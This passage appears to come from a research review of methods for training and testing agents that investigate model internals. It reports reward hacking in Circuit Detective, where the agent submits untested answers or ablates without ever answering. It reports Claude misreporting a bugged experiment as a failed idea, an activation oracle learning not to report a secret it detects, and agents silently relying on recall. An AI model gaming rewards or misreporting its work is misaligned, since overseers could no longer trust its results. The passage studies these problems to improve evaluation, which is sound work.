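After ten passes through the data, the similarity score rose from 1.20 to 1.51. The same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. But the score given by Opus 5, which took no part in the training, rose by almost the same amount, from 1.33 to 1.64. That score had been slightly higher, at 1.67, after the seventh pass, so longer training would probably have helped little.

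Training was not clearly better than prompting. Gemini scored 1.62 with written skills alone, although it is a different model and the team divided the projects differently for that test. In both experiments, the model made one prediction from a real human history. Neither experiment shows what happens when a model acts on its own decisions and its errors compound.

### Resembling a researcher and choosing well

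The main objection to this reward is that it measures how closely a model's prediction matches a human decision, good or bad. A model gets full reward for predicting a choice that the researchers later abandoned, and none for a better idea that nobody tried. The reward also favors common decisions, even though the most valuable step in an interpretability trace may be an unusual one. A model that is unsure what a person did next will usually score best by predicting the most common kind of decision.

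Gong and colleagues use the score because researchers have no settled way to assess how effective any given research decision will be. Human histories at least provide a fixed reference, and the judge doesn't have to run any experiments.

Resemblance would be a reasonable substitute for quality if the two were correlated. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *IdeaTaste*, though they studied whole research proposals rather than single experiments. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the agents' proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which.

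The reviewers expected proposals that matched a human paper to be more successful than those that matched none (54.2 against 46.6 on a 0–100 scale), but rated the two groups almost the same overall (39.2 and 37.9). Among the models, Llama 4 Scout's proposals covered the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered far fewer and received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Rewarding proposals for resembling human ideas could therefore have favored the lowest-rated model.

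The agents also matched human papers on the problem much more often than on the approach. This is partly because approaches are more specific, and human papers also match each other more often on the problem. Still, the gap suggests that people's concrete choices may be the most useful part of their traces, and the ResearchTrails score omits the details of those choices.

### Judging decisions by their quality

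Another option is to train on decisions that were good by some independent standard. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with 350 records of AI agents training other models. It kept a record only if the agent followed the rules and closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and a reference version that its developers had trained to follow instructions.

A successful project can still include bad decisions, so the language model GLM-5.3 judged each decision three times, and the majority verdict was used. It checked whether the agent had interpreted the evidence correctly, made a sensible choice given the evidence available at the time, and carried the choice out properly. About 92% of decisions passed. Messages that contained faulty decisions were kept in the training data as context but excluded from the loss.

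The team tested GLM-5.3 on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model. It scored 36.6 before training, 45.6 after SFT on the complete records, and 48.2 after SFT without the faulty decisions. Leaving out messages with failed tool calls instead gave 45.1, slightly worse than using the complete records, so checking for technical errors doesn't replace judging the reasoning. The training data overlapped with one of the six test tasks, but scores also rose on the other five.

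As in Scientist World, these records came from AI agents working on tasks with a reliable score. The same treatment of mistakes could be useful for human interpretability traces. An agent could read how an expert chose the wrong baseline and then noticed the error, but learn to imitate only how the expert noticed it.

### Choosing experiments without human traces

Strong models may already choose experiments well enough not to need this training. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this ability on eight AI research problems like those that frontier laboratories work on, such as selecting training data for a language model. They keep the exact tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

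The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. It describes each experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and writes a report, and the model then plans the next one. It can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, at least two on each task. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

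Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this may come from general progress rather than training for this skill. If so, someone who spends a year collecting human traces may find that new models no longer need them. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so the models have mainly become faster at reaching good results.

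The tasks also have a fast and reliable score, which interpretability usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The comparison also favored the experts, who had seen the scoring method. Even so, models may lose much of their advantage when they have to work out what counts as success.

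Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. A trace could clearly demonstrate the experts' habits, which apply directly to ablation and patching experiments.

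Extra thinking time may encourage some good habits without any demonstrations. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval for that increase includes zero.

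Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this isn't evidence that people would have done better in the time available.

### An overnight experiment on sparse autoencoders

*TasteVal* covers AI research in general, but *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an informal experiment on an interpretability tool. A researcher in the MATS training programme left Claude Opus 4.6 running overnight to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data source with about 16,000 planted features. Because the true features are known, the benchmark can give an F1 score for how accurately an SAE detects them.

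In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, the score reached 0.97, matching that of a classifier trained on the true features.

Claude found two of the five successful changes by reading papers. One adapts a 2010 method, new to the researcher, that calculates what the SAE's first reconstruction missed and uses this to correct the encoding. Two other changes were already options in the researcher's code, and the researcher had hinted at one of them. The fifth was the researcher's idea. In this experiment, Claude needed no record of how people had improved SAEs before, but it did use human ideas.

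Claude's weaknesses were similar to those Goodfire saw in its own agent. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing an idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. It also kept building on its first successes and needed prompting to try something very different.

The improvements may not carry over to real language models. The researcher suspects that Claude partly fitted its design to this one artificial data source, and the 2010 method seemed to fail on a language model at the setting that had worked best. Measurements on real models are noisy, and testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000. At that price, an agent can't try dozens of ideas and keep whichever scores best, so it has to choose its experiments carefully.

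## Training an agent to run experiments on model internals

An agent that runs its own experiments has to continue from whatever it did before, including its mistakes, which the models that learned from ResearchTrails did not have to do. It can therefore choose single steps well and still do badly over a whole investigation.

### How small errors build up

Suppose an agent makes a bad choice on 5% of its steps and an investigation takes 14 steps. If the bad choices are independent, about 49% of investigations (0.95¹⁴) will have none.

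One error would matter little if the agent then carried on as an expert would. But a model trained only on expert traces has seen only the situations that experts get into, and after a mistake it may face one that no trace contains. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of errors can therefore grow with the square of the task's length:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

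J is the expected cost of a whole run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the learner departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert encounters. One factor of T arises because the first error can come at any step, and the other because that error can make every later step go wrong. With 14 steps and a 5% error rate, T²ε is 9.8. If each error affected only its own step, the total would be 0.7.

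The 9.8 is an upper limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which each output depends on the previous one, and the formula for that example gives an average of 3.5 errors in 14 steps. Language models may also recover better than the theory assumes, because their original training data includes many examples of people noticing and fixing mistakes. But they don't do this reliably. For example, Claude missed a bug in the overnight SAE experiment.

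### Having experts correct the agent's own runs

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains the learner on expert demonstrations, then lets it run. An expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner got into. The developer adds these corrections to the original data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats the process. In their tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods on both a racing game, with a person as the expert, and *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

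With enough rounds, the T² in the limit becomes uT, apart from a constant. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If an error ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

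Errors in interpretability work differ in how many experiments they affect. An agent that patches the wrong attention head wastes one experiment and can then patch another head. But an agent that averages activations over the wrong sentences, as Wang and colleagues first did with the IOI circuit, gets misleading numbers from every ablation that uses those averages. An expert who takes over has to find the source of the problem and repeat the experiments. Corrections are most useful soon after an error like this, before the agent runs more experiments that depend on it.

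DAgger is harder for specialists than an ordinary recording because they have to read an unfamiliar investigation, often with poor code and odd choices, and work out the best next step. Four rounds of 50 runs with 14 steps each would need 2,800 corrections. At three minutes each, that is 140 hours, or $9,800 at the $70 an hour that DECODE's specialists earned. Three minutes may be too little for the later steps of a long run, and Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires more rounds for longer tasks.

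A developer could save much of this time by having a language model flag steps that look doubtful and sending only those to an expert. The expert should see only what the agent had seen at that point, because someone who knows where the planted circuit is will tend to recommend the experiment that finds it, even if the evidence so far gives no reason to run it.

### Circuit Detective

A limited search in December 2026 found only two projects that had trained agents to run experiments on model internals, and neither used human traces. One is Circuit Detective, which a developer built in under 48 hours for a 2026 hackathon and describes in *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?*

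The agent is Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. It has four tools. One ranks the target model's attention heads by how strongly they show a given behaviour, one ablates a head and reports how much the behaviour drops, one measures the behaviour in the unmodified model, and one submits an answer and ends the run. Software computes the reward from the known answer and the agent's tool calls, without a judge model.

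In phase 1, the agent had to find the main induction head in a two-layer toy transformer. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. RL alone worked badly because the agent rarely submitted an answer, so GRPO had few successful attempts to learn from.

The developer therefore began with 64 steps of SFT on synthetic demonstrations, which showed only the shortest route of ranking the heads and then submitting. This brought the success rate to 10.4%, and 200 steps of GRPO raised it to 79.2%. But the agent had learned to look up the answer with the ranking tool, which puts the right head at the top. It ran an ablation in only 6.2% of its attempts.

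Phase 2 was meant to make the agent test its answer. The agent got full reward only if it submitted the right head after an ablation had shown that removing that head changed the behaviour. The table gives the results of the main runs.

| Run | Used ablation | Submitted an answer | Right answer | Right answer with a causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 6.2% | 81.2% | 79.2% | Not required |
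| Phase 2, small reward for an untested right answer | 12.5% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Phase 2, large bonus for ablation | 95.8% | 2.1% | At most 2.1% | 0% |
| Phase 2, final version | 100% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

In the first phase 2 run, the agent could still earn a small reward for a correct answer it hadn't tested. It collected that reward without ever ablating the head it submitted. An outcome evaluation would have scored this run at 83.3% and missed the problem.

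The developer then added a large bonus for ablation and a severe penalty for submitting an untested head. The agent began testing heads constantly and almost never answered, because ablation guaranteed a reward and submitting risked a large loss. Once nearly every attempt stopped after the ablations, GRPO had few completed runs to compare with them. The agent therefore could not learn that submitting a tested head earned a higher reward, and longer training would probably not have helped.

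### What the 97.7% measures

The final version uses a simpler task with two candidate heads, and the ranking tool puts the wrong one first. In two more runs on this task, the agent again refused to answer, so the developer changed the environment. Once the agent had ablated both candidates, the tool's output included a notice that the next call had to be a submission. The developer also shortened the tool outputs to match the format of the demonstrations and added many examples of the final step. Of 1,152 demonstration records, 864 showed the agent submitting an answer.

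These changes make the last figure much less impressive. The tool output names the next call and has a "must_submit" field for the head, shown in the developer's description with the placeholder "LxHy". If the real output contains the right head, the agent doesn't need to read its own ablation results. The planted head was also not randomised, so the model could have memorised it from the demonstrations.

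Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT, which had reached 94.9% after 1,536 steps. GRPO added seven successes in 256 attempts, a gain small enough to be chance. After training, the agent made the same four calls in 251 of the 256 attempts, a sequence that a short script could run: rank the heads, ablate one, ablate the other, and submit.

The agent failed on harder tasks. With randomised planted circuits, it learned either to ablate often or to submit often, but not to do both in the right order. On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the agent solved no cases, and its F1 score rose from 0 to 0.006. The developer reports these failures and says that most of phase 2's gain came from targeted SFT.

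Circuit Detective is still useful evidence about how to train such an agent. A few synthetic demonstrations were enough to teach the agent the order of the tool calls, so specialists don't need to spend time demonstrating it. The developer also found that the agent went wrong at the final step and added examples of what to do from there, which resembles DAgger. A program could write these corrections because the right step was obvious, but choosing which of several surprising results to pursue takes an expert.

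Human traces would have the same format problem. A researcher's notebook looks very different from the tool outputs an agent receives, so a developer would have to convert the traces or have people do their work with the agent's tools.

### Rewards that miss part of the mechanism

Even rewarding an agent for causal evidence can train it to overlook important heads. Circuit Detective credits a head if ablating it alone reduces the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, ablating head 10 in layer 8, an S-Inhibition Head, caused the largest such drop on IOI. An agent would earn little credit for finding the Name Movers, because backup heads compensate when one is ablated.

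Khadka (2026) found this in practice in *MechRL*. The agent is a small neural network that chooses which part of GPT-2 small to remove. It uses no language and no demonstrations. An early version ablated one attention head at a time, and its reward was the damage to the task minus the damage to ordinary text prediction. The subtraction discourages the agent from choosing heads that the model uses for everything.

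The agent learned to find the most damaging head almost perfectly. Its ten most frequent choices for IOI included three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and none of the Name Movers. The reward caused the agent to miss the Name Movers, since even a test of all 144 heads ranked one well-known Name Mover 138th. Khadka concludes that the method finds a circuit's bottlenecks, which are only some of its parts.

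In the current version of MechRL, the agent removes connections between components and is rewarded according to how faithful the remaining circuit is. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, too many for the agent to search, so a standard attribution method first picks 3,000 candidates. Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven others.

The agent had learned something general about which connections to remove. Khadka trained it for 80 more rounds on each new behaviour and compared it with an agent trained from scratch for 200 rounds. The agent trained from scratch produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, and they were usually no more faithful. Khadka also checked whether the circuits were real mechanisms or only good at earning the reward. For the six new behaviours whose components people had already identified, the first agent's circuits contained most or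 all of those components.

However, an existing algorithm, ACDC, found a smaller circuit than MechRL on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. For IOI, its circuit had 211 connections and MechRL's had 1,123, although MechRL's was somewhat more faithful (0.96 against 0.90).

ACDC runs the model about 8,300 times per behaviour on average, compared with 2,500 for the trained agent. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to analyse more than 100 behaviours before it used fewer runs in total than ACDC. If each new behaviour also needed the further training, which takes about 40,000 runs, the agent would always use more runs than ACDC.

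MechRL is evidence that an agent can learn a transferable skill without human traces when software can score every attempt. The skill is narrow, though, because MechRL returns a list of connections and someone still has to work out what those connections do, which was the task HyVE's agents faced.

Other trained investigators don't look inside the target. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work that used RL to train agents to find prompts that draw out a specified harmful behaviour. This task suits RL because software can run each prompt and check the reply.

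### Training a model to read activations

Developers can also skip the investigation and train a model to answer questions about activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. The copy receives a question with a few placeholder tokens in it, and the program adds the target's activations at those positions. If h is the copy's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation from the target, the new value is:

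h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the added activation has the same length as the one already there. The rest of the model can then process it like any other input.

The training answers come from the text that produced the activations, so nobody has to interpret the activations. Some questions ask about the instructions the target had received, such as what tone to use. Others are yes-or-no questions from existing data sets, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the activations. About a million examples were enough, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end GPU.

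Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that were hiding information. In one test, based on the game Taboo, the target model gives clues to a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. In another test, an auditing agent did as well with an oracle's answers as with the output of a specialised tool that, unlike the oracle, needed tuning for each task.

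Results on ordinary models were much worse. The blog post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier account of the research on safety-relevant tasks, reports that 49.4% of an oracle's answers were generic. When asked what number the target model was about to produce, the oracle answered "the number 10" for problems with answers as different as 138 and −8369.

The clearest test used pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing. At certain points, the researchers made the target's text identical in both versions, so that only the earlier context differed. An oracle that reads the target's state should then answer differently for the two. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave both versions the same answer about whether information was missing, probably because it relied on the nearby words.

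Better training data helps to some extent. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had a language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the activations in the first part. With this and other changes, its score on a new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracle still often invented details.

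Asking the oracle the same question several times can show which answers to trust. In a Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question and kept a word only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 94.3% on the answers that passed, compared with 46.6% without the filter, but only about a fifth of the questions had an answer that passed. The oracle's own statements of confidence are a poor substitute. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that these statements gave almost no information about an answer's correctness when researchers steered the oracle.

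More training on the model under investigation can make an oracle worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from Taboo models and tested whether they could name the secret word. When the target models had been trained only on the game and gave clues freely, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret 35% of the time.

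The secret word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had learned not to report it. The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example and never helped answer a question. An agent trained on many traces from a single target could likewise learn to overlook whatever is always true of that target. Developers should therefore train agents on traces from many targets and test them on new targets.

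### Learning from reconstruction and from experiments

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The first model's reward is the negative squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, so a description that preserves more of the information gets a higher reward.

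This training also needed an SFT stage first, because an untrained describer produces nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the text summaries used as demonstrations. After SFT, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals, and RL raised this to between 60% and 80%. A penalty keeps the describer close to its style after SFT, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, and nothing else in the reward requires readable English.

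The descriptions can suggest hypotheses that an investigator would otherwise miss. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. Agents with these descriptions also did better than agents with other tools at finding why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

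But the reward doesn't require a description to be true. A description that mentions a king who isn't in the text can still be rewarded if its reference to the right dynasty helps to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the descriptions against facts already recorded in the data set, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. These facts provide known answers without the need to plant a behaviour in a model.

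Experiments can also supply the answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learned to predict the result of activation patching. In a typical example, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" while the experiment patches in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the trained model predicts whether the target's answer will change. Untrained models mostly guessed at random. Trained models did better, and Qwen3-8B best predicted the effects of patching Qwen3-8B.

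This skill is closer to what an investigation agent needs. It would help the agent make the predictions that a good trace records before each experiment, and software can generate as many training examples as the developer's compute budget allows. Training on these examples doesn't teach the agent how to come up with hypotheses, though.

None of these models replaces an investigator. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an oracle reveals nothing about the mechanism and can't test a hypothesis by intervening on the target. An oracle also leaves no steps for a process evaluation to examine. It is more useful as one of the agent's tools, and the agent can check its reports with ablation or patching.

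### Choosing a training signal

The right training signal depends on whether software can score the work and where the agent makes mistakes. The suggestions below are inferences from these projects, since nobody has compared the options on the same interpretability task.

| Situation | Training signal | What specialists have to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misuses its tools or never submits an answer | SFT on a few synthetic demonstrations | Check the examples | The agent learns a fixed routine |
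| The agent lacks judgement that nobody can write down as rules, such as turning a vague clue into a hypothesis | SFT on human demonstrations | Record whole investigations with their reasons | Errors build up, and the agent copies bad habits |
| The agent starts well but gets into situations that the demonstrations don't cover | Expert corrections | Read the agent's runs and choose the next step | High cost, and corrections based on hindsight |
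| Developers can produce many varied targets with known answers | RL with planted ground truth | Design the targets and look for shortcuts | The skill may not carry over to ordinary models |
| Text or automatic experiments supply the answers | Training an oracle or a predictor of results | Test it on new targets | Vague or invented answers |

For most projects, it makes sense to start with synthetic demonstrations and then use RL on planted targets. The demonstrations come first because RL does little to improve an agent that never finishes an investigation. The answer and the number of relevant components would vary from target to target. Some targets should include backup components, so that ablating one head at a time gives the wrong answer and the agent has to try combinations.

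Developers should test the reward as thoroughly as the agent. The agent should get credit for a causal test only if it later submits an answer, so that it has no incentive to keep testing without finishing. The test must also have been capable of ruling out a rival hypothesis, because otherwise the agent can earn credit with a routine ablation. Before a long training run, the developer could score a few simple scripts, such as one that always submits the top-ranked head and one that ablates everything. If a script earns nearly full reward, the agent will probably learn to behave the same way as the script.

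Specialists would then work mainly on the runs that still fail. If they can identify the step where the agent went wrong, correcting that step takes less work than recording a new demonstration. Whole human traces are worth collecting when the agent doesn't know how to begin, or when experts can recognise a good decision but no planted target can be used to reward it. The developer should keep some of those traces out of training to test the agent later.

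## Testing agents against human explanations

One way to test an investigation agent is to give it a problem that experts have already solved and compare the answers. Researchers in astrophysics and machine learning test agents similarly, by asking them to reproduce published papers. Agreement is good evidence of skill only if the experts were right and the agent had to investigate to reach the same answer, and in interpretability either condition can fail.

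### Six circuits with published explanations

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) collects six circuits that other researchers had already explained. Two perform IOI, one in GPT-2 small and the other in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Each of the other four either completes a range of years with a later year, supplies the last letter of an acronym, names the colour of an object, or names the object in a given box. The circuits have 8 to 64 components, which the original papers sort by role into two to seven groups, such as the Name Mover Heads.

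The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and explains one component at a time. It receives 20 example prompts, the token position where the component matters, and attention patterns and logit lens readings for ten prompts. It then designs its own experiments, which must include activation patching. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then groups the components using only the finished descriptions.

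A judge model, GPT-5, reads each of the agent's explanations and picks the human description that fits it best. The main score is the share of components that the judge matches to the right group. A second score does the same for the agent's descriptions of whole groups. A third score, which doesn't use the judge, pairs the agent's groups with the experts' groups to maximize their overlap, then counts the components that fall in matching groups.

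For comparison, the team built a "one-shot" system, in which the same Claude model receives the results of every tool on ten prompts, including patching with randomly chosen alternative prompts, and must give an explanation straight away. Both systems scored fairly well, though neither consistently matched the experts. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, so its extra experiments brought no clear benefit.

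The extra experiments may add little, since the agent starts with much of the evidence that the one-shot system gets. The scoring is also too coarse to show a modest benefit. In the box task, 40 of the 64 entries in the answer key share one label, so an agent that gave that label every time would score 62.5%. In the year task, one group consists of four MLP layers and the other of eight attention heads, so an agent could sort them correctly by type without running an experiment.

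### What a matching answer can hide

Haklay and colleagues show part of the agent's work on one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9. The agent saw that the head attends strongly to the recipient's name and wrote down five possible reasons. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. It also reported that the head doesn't respond this way to companies or other non-human entities.

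This is sensible work that the one-shot system could not have done. Outcome evaluation gives no credit for such work, which the team sees as a flaw, but the same scoring also hides mistakes. The agent credited this one head with both selecting and copying the name, although the selection depends on the S-Inhibition Heads. A judge that only has to choose the closest of six descriptions would probably still choose "Name Mover".

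The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could support. A judge that looks only for the best match does not penalise unsupported claims like this.

### Errors in the answer key

Some disagreements were at least partly the experts' fault. Earlier researchers had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

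The label has some basis. A head that attended at random would attend to the previous token much less often in a long text, and the original label described the head's role in IOI sentences, not in text generally. Still, an agent that reported an inconsistent pattern would have lost credit, even though its description would have been more accurate than the answer key.

The box task has a bigger problem of this kind. Its largest group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the object in the correct box and copy it to the output. But 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object on fewer than half of 500 prompts. For five heads, the object that the logit lens ranked first was a wrong one from the prompt more than half the time.

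Patching gave more support to the original label. Replacing a head's activity raised the probability of the right object by at least 1% in only 3% to 18% of prompts, depending on the head, so the heads rarely made the right answer less likely. However, a head with no effect would also pass this check. The label covers most of the circuit, so doubt about it affects most of the score.

The numbers behind a published explanation may not reproduce exactly. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. In one human-written project, the agent found an overlapping circuit but measured a logit correlation of 0.72, compared with the original 0.66. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations. It is too small to discredit the circuit, but it would matter if a grader expected an agent to reproduce the original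 figure.

### Recall and informed guessing

An agent can also agree with the experts because it has read their paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, it named 16 of the 18 heads in their answer key and gave each the right role, without experiments or web access. The key omits the eight Backup Name Movers.

The agent's ordinary reports showed little sign of this knowledge. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used terms that differed from the original paper's. It also made mistakes, even though it could have recited most of the answer. One explanation from the one-shot system used the term "name mover", but a developer reading a few other reports could easily have concluded that Claude was working from the evidence alone.

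The judge, GPT-5, also reproduced part of the answer from memory, naming two of the three Name Movers but mislabeling two duplicate-detecting heads as previous-token heads. This could affect the grading because the agent's summary of its findings on the Name Mover begins with "Layer 9, Head 9", so the judge could match the head from memory instead of assessing the explanation.

Claude didn't recognise the box task in any of several attempts, but it could guess roughly how a model would do it. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and later heads find the box in the question and retrieve its object. This broadly resembles the published account, except that Claude placed the retrieval in layers 8 to 11, while the value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But the judge scores only the description of a component's role, so a plausible guess could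 earn credit without any evidence.

Only a few circuits have detailed published explanations, and most involve simple tasks with an obvious candidate algorithm. Newer models are also more likely to have seen those explanations in training. A higher score from a newer agent could therefore reflect better recall, better guessing or better research.

### The noise test

To find out whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Their program shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the real ones:

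result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0, the agent receives the real result, and at α = 1 it receives only shuffled numbers. The team tested both systems at seven noise levels, three times each. Accuracy hardly fell up to α = 0.7, then dropped substantially.

The drop shows that the score doesn't come from recall alone, because a model that only recited the paper would do equally well with meaningless results. The lack of a drop at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the right name and 0.02 to each of ten other tokens. At α = 0.7, the right name still gets about 0.25 (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.02), while the token that received the 0.80 in the shuffle gets about 0.57.

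In one prompt, the wrong token usually looks more important. But if the program shuffles each prompt separately, the false peak moves from prompt to prompt while the right name stays at 0.25. An agent could find the true pattern by comparing ten prompts or remember it from the paper, and the test can't show which it did.

The drop also doesn't rule out that recall makes a difference when the results are real. The agent has instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that knows the circuit could follow that instruction when the results are nonsense, but still use its knowledge to choose the right hypothesis when the results support that hypothesis.

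### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output.

The weights of a head fall into two parts. The key and query weights (KQ) determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. For each pair of heads, the program swaps the KQ weights and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. It then does the same with the OV weights. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is:

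dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The team measured the distances on 40 examples per task.

The silhouette score measures how close heads are to others in their own group and how far they are from the rest. If a is a head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean better grouping. The table gives the average over all heads.

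| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, average | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

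The experts' groups scored well above random ones, so the measure detects some real structure. But their scores are still low. A score of 0.21 means a typical head is only about a fifth closer to its own group than to the nearest other one. For coloured objects, the experts' groups scored almost zero, so either the published grouping is weak or swapping misses what those heads have in common.

The agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts' on three tasks. That comparison favours the agent, because it sets the best of 15 groupings against a single human one. On the acronym circuit, which has only eight heads, the agent's score varied widely from run to run and averaged below zero.

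A more practical use of the silhouette score is to choose among an agent's own runs. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. The correlation was only 0.03 on the fifth task, IOI in Pythia-160M.

The measure has limits. It scores the groups but not the explanations, so an agent could sort every head correctly and still describe each group wrongly. Two heads that barely affect the output will look alike even if they do different things. Heads in distant layers may do the same job but expect different kinds of input, and swapping them would then disrupt both. Memorization also remains a problem, because a model that recited the published groups would score as well as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

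### Experts, an agent and Delphi on 27 SAE features

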